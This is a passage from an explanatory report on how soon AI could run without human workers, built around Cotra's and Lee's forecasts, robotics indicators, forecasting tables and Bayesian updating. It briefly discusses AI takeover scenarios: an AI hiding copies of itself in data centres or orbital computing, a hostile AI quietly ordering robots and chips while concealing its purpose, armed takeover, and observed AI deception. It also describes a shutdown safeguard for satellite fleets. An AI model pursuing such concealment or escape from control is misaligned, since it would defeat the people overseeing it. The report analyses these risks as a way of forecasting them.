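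Self-copying factories in space therefore have little effect on whether a takeover could happen in the next ten or twenty years, but they could help one last. People who regained control of Earth might still face an industry on the Moon that no longer needed outside supplies, and they would have to send spacecraft to stop it.

Orbital computing could matter much sooner. If SpaceX flew all 145 cleared launches with full loads and achieved its planned 100 kilowatts per tonne, it could add about 1.5 gigawatts of computing in orbit a year, more than its two Memphis data centres provide. That would be plenty for a dangerous AI to run on. Governments would find it harder to seize than data centres on the ground, although an AI could also hide copies of itself in thousands of those.

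The owners of such a fleet could make it easier to shut down by controlling the AI chips separately from the systems that steer each satellite. People could then stop the computing and leave the steering on. Switching off a whole fleet at once would be dangerous because satellites have to avoid collisions. In 2025 Starlink's satellites made more than 1,000 automatic manoeuvres a day to do this.

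## What evidence would shorten or lengthen the estimates

Cotra's and Lee's estimates differ by decades, but they would look at much the same evidence to find out who is right. At the end of their June 2026 debate, Collier asked what evidence from the next two or three years might show whether the ten-year forecast was on track.

### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Cotra wants to know why robots don't have good hands. She asked whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the problem would be cost, which usually falls as factories make more of something. If nobody could build one at any price, Lee would probably be right that robots need a different kind of body. She would also like to see graphs of how fast hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make. She expects general-purpose robot software to improve meaningfully in the next couple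 of years, and said total stagnation would lengthen her estimate for the robot route. GPT-6 Astra's success with robots a few months later makes stagnation unlikely.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He thinks large numbers can partly make up for poor quality, so a rapid rise in the number of mediocre humanoids would suggest that he was wrong.

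Shipments have grown far faster than some analysts expected. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast shipments of 38,000 in 2030, and companies shipped that many in the first nine months of 2026. But Lee stated his test in June 2026, when much of this growth had already happened, and most of the robots went to entertainment, research and data collection. The growth should change his mind only if it continues and the buyers put the robots to work.

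Lee and Cotra disagree about whether the robots have to be humanoid. Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine", because he expects specialised machines to keep needing people for the last few per cent of each job. Cotra counts any machine that takes over tasks in the AI supply chain. If a mine replaced 95 of its 100 workers with driverless trucks and fixed machinery, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would see what he predicted, because five people would still be doing what the machines can't.

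Lee's test could miss progress made without humanoids. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that a humanoid is rarely the best robot for an industrial task, and that thousands of driverless trucks already work in remote mines. If wheeled robots with simple grippers took over the last five jobs, the mine would run without people or humanoids. Counting the people a site still needs would test both forecasts, whatever shape the machines had.

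### Signs and thresholds

It helps to choose thresholds in advance, because vague milestones make it easy to explain away a surprise. Cotra warns in Planned Obsolescence that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. In the table, an asterisk marks a threshold chosen only as an illustration. The thresholds for hands follow from Cotra's remarks, and those for reducers, the gears in robot joints, follow from Epoch AI's estimates.

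| Sign | Measure | Would shorten the estimates | Would lengthen them | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better hands | What a skilled person can do by operating the hand remotely | Clear gains every year | No gains by 2029 | Arrival |
| Faster learning | Hours of demonstrations a robot needs to do a new job 99% reliably | Under 1* | Over 100 in 2030* | Arrival |
| Unattended success | Share of unfamiliar repair jobs finished without help | 99% by 2030* | Under 80% in 2030* | Arrival |
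| Durability | Average working hours between failures | 2,000 by 2030* | Under 200 in 2030* | Both |
| Productive purchases | Humanoids bought in a year for industrial work | 500,000 in 2029* | Under 60,000 in 2029* | Build-out |
| Supply of reducers | World output compared with early 2026 | Tenfold by 2030 | Less than fourfold by 2030 | Build-out |
| Factories without people | Months a factory runs with nobody going in, even for repairs | 6 by 2030* | Under a week in 2030* | Arrival |
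| Human labour behind AI | People needed to sustain an AI population of a given size | Half as many by 2029* | No fall by 2029* | Both |
| Autonomous weapons | How long a large force can fight without human decisions | Weeks* | Minutes, with people able to stop it* | Date of an armed takeover, not of self-sufficiency |
| Closure off Earth | Share of its own mass that a working lunar system can make | 90%, including motors, by 2035* | No working motor by 2040* | Build-out |

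Unattended success matters most when the job is also unfamiliar, and robots have not so far managed both together. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no human help. DYNA's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. But each napkin or towel was nearly identical to the last, and the robots did little else. Figure's robots, working in homes they had never entered before, completed only 56 per cent of their chores.

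Cabling is a good job to watch because data centres need so much of it. By February 2026, no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer case. In the closest laboratory test, a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without failing, but took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach connectors on flexible cables to battery packs at human speed, with 99 per cent reliability. A robot that could do this in a cramped, unfamiliar rack would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's dates.

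The durability thresholds come from the repair calculation for a robot fleet. If each repair took 20 robot-hours, including making the parts, a fleet whose robots averaged 200 hours between failures would use 10 per cent of its work on repairs. At 2,000 hours between failures, it would use 1 per cent.

The purchase estimates start from the roughly 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, or about 8,000 a year. If that annual rate doubled every six months, it would reach about 500,000 in 2029, compared with 64,000 if it doubled every year.

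The threshold for human labour is modest compared with what the ten-year forecast requires. If AI now needs 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess, the number would have to halve about 13 times to reach 3,000:

halvings = log₂(30,000,000 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 13.3

To do that in ten years, the number would have to halve about every nine months, though it probably won't fall so steadily. It might hardly change for years and then drop quickly once general-purpose robots can do the scattered jobs, so a slow start would be evidence against Cotra's forecast but wouldn't refute it.

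Developments in space should change the estimates little, because AI would probably become self-sufficient on Earth first. A lunar factory that made its own motors would be useful mainly as a public demonstration that machines can maintain and copy each other.

### How far one observation should move an estimate

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views, with invented numbers. On the faster view, self-sufficient AI has a 50 per cent chance of existing within ten years. On the slower view, the chance is 3 per cent. The combined chance is:

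0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 3% ≈ 27%

Robots are due to take a difficult repair test. The faster view gives them a 60 per cent chance of passing by the deadline, and the slower view gives them 20 per cent. If they pass, they have done something three times likelier on the faster view, so the odds between the views change from 1:1 to 3:1. The faster view now gets three-quarters of the weight:

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 3% ≈ 38%

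If the robots fail, the odds move the other way. The faster view gave failure a 40 per cent chance and the slower view gave it 80 per cent, so the slower view becomes twice as likely as the faster one:

⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 3% ≈ 19%

If a robot passes the test by the deadline, the estimate should rise by about 12 percentage points, and if none does, it should fall by about 8. People tend to notice when a robot passes and forget when a deadline goes by without a pass. Someone who raised the estimate after every success but never lowered it after a failure would end up expecting AI to be self-sufficient soon, however often robots failed.

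A second success of the same strength would raise the estimate from 38 to about 45 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. If one software update enabled robots both to fold towels and to make beds, the second result would add little evidence.

### Videos, targets and sales

A video of a robot doing something impressive barely changes the estimate, because companies would release such videos whether the faster or the slower view is right. If the chance of seeing one this year were 95 per cent on the faster view and 90 per cent on the slower view, seeing one would raise the combined estimate by less than one percentage point.

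Rivière and Denain give several examples of how much a robot video can leave out. A Berkeley robot appeared to assemble a shelf, but a person put in all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door with a key, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that lock. The company collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks in this series, and its robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average. A long, unedited video with a count of failures is much better evidence, especially if outsiders choose the objects.

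Announced targets are weak evidence for a similar reason. A company that wants investors and customers will announce a high target whether or not it can meet it. Forecasters also disagree about how much weight to give these targets. On a Metaculus question about whether Tesla would mass-produce humanoids, one user gave a probability of 99.9 per cent, citing Musk's remarks on an earnings call, and two months later another gave 1 per cent, citing Tesla's history of delays. Agility's factory makes only a small fraction of its target, which shows why estimates should assume output well below what companies announce.

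Sales to laboratories and theme parks are useful evidence about build-out time because they show that factories can make robots. They are much weaker evidence about arrival time, since a researcher may buy a robot precisely because it doesn't work well yet, and a robot can entertain people without doing useful work. Fortune (2025) reported that Disney would soon have a walking robot of the snowman Olaf roaming its parks, while speakers at a conference for humanoid enthusiasts still doubted that truly humanlike robots would be common anytime soon.

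Investment can also grow before robots become useful. Investors put about $3 billion into humanoids in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, according to State of AI, a site run by investors. It recommends watching whether customers renew their contracts, how much they use the robots, how often people have to intervene and how much maintenance the robots need. A factory that ordered another 500 humanoids after using 50 for a year would be better evidence of usefulness than any new investment.

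A low price can mislead too. Metaculus forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would be available for under $20,000 by 2030. What matters for Lee's argument is the cost of the work it does:

cost per useful hour = (price + repairs) ÷ hours of useful work

A $20,000 robot that wore out after 500 useful hours would cost $40 an hour, even without repairs. A $100,000 robot that worked for 20,000 hours and needed another $100,000 in repairs would cost $10 an hour.

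### How people could miss the early signs

Most of the useful figures belong to private companies. A chip factory doesn't have to publish how often a technician opens a machine, and it may keep the number secret because publishing it would help competitors. BMW and Figure, for example, didn't publish how often people had to help the robot in their trial. A company could automate most of its maintenance long before outsiders knew.

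Even the companies might not know when machines reached adequacy, because nobody would try running a factory without people that early. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common, AI does most of the research, and people still do odd tasks throughout the supply chain. Nobody would be sure how hard those people were to replace.

A sudden improvement in learning would leave even less warning. If new AI systems needed a hundredth as much data to learn a physical job, robots' past learning rates would be a poor guide to how fast they could learn new work. Counts of workers might look normal until robots already in factories received the new software, so a drop in the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a job is probably the best early sign of this route. Cotra's other route, through tiny machines that copy themselves, might not show up in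 any figures about robots.

Cotra thinks a hostile AI that tried to take over before it was self-sufficient would have to take steps to become more self-sufficient, and people could look for those steps. An unexplained order for robots or spare chips might be one. But a capable system would try to hide its purpose, and the same order from a company racing to automate would look normal.

### Who is tracking the signs

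Epoch AI released a series of robotics questions with the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026, alongside its report on production. The table gives Metaculus estimates from early December, except for the computer estimate, which is from June and comes from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
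| When robots on sale can build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 | 19 |
| When general-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |
| A $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 80% | 31 |
| Armed forces deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031 | 50% | 85 |
| Russia or Ukraine deploys a million ground robots in one year before 2031 | 25% | 53 |
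| Chinese makers' share of high-precision reducers shipped worldwide at the end of 2030 | 67% | 11 |

The house question is the most relevant to the dispute between Cotra and Lee. Building a house takes many steps in a place that keeps changing, and in February 2026 robots could not assemble flat-pack furniture. If robots could build a house by 2032 and were good enough to start Lee's build-out of 10 to 20 years, his reasoning would give a date between 2042 and 2052 instead of about 2076. But those robots might still be unable to repair a lithography machine, or might wear out too soon to be worth mass-producing.

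Only 16 people have answered that question, so a few new forecasters could move the date by years. The estimate for the $500 billion project changed by nine percentage points in one week. The forecasts are also not fully independent of Epoch AI's report, because its co-author Yann Rivière wrote the questions.

The military questions depend on politics as much as on technology. Forecasters on Metaculus note that Ukraine had about 15,000 ground robots in 2025 and expected 30,000 in 2026. To reach a million in 2030, that number would have to double about every nine and a half months, and the war would probably have to continue. If the war ended, the total could fall short of a million even if robots had improved greatly. Four-legged robots have trouble with mud, but an army could pass the threshold of 5,000 without any breakthrough, because that is only about 6 per cent of the number factories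 made in 2025.

The table has no questions about how long robots run between repairs, how long factories run without people or how many workers AI needs. These measures would test the two forecasts better than the size of an investment project.

RAND's 2025 extinction report found that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction, and these can also serve as risk indicators. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that developers were already building more autonomous AI and had observed AI with a capacity for deception. The ability to operate without human maintainers is therefore likely to be among the last of the four to appear, and the signs about robots and factories measure that ability.

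As stated, these conditions are all-or-nothing, so they give little warning unless someone also measures progress towards them. RAND researchers have since tried a more mathematical approach. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three risk indicators from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. Such models seem well suited to a self-sufficient AI population.

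Cotra's proposed count of the people AI still needs may be the most useful measurement. In her debate with Lee, she suggested starting with questions such as how automated TSMC and power production are now.

Employment figures would give only an upper limit on the number of workers a company needs, because it may employ people it could manage without. It would be better to keep staff out of one automated production line for a week and record each time someone had to go in. Repeating the test each year would show which jobs still needed people and whether the line could run longer without them. Companies might object to the cost of a stoppage, but they could begin with a single line during a planned slowdown.
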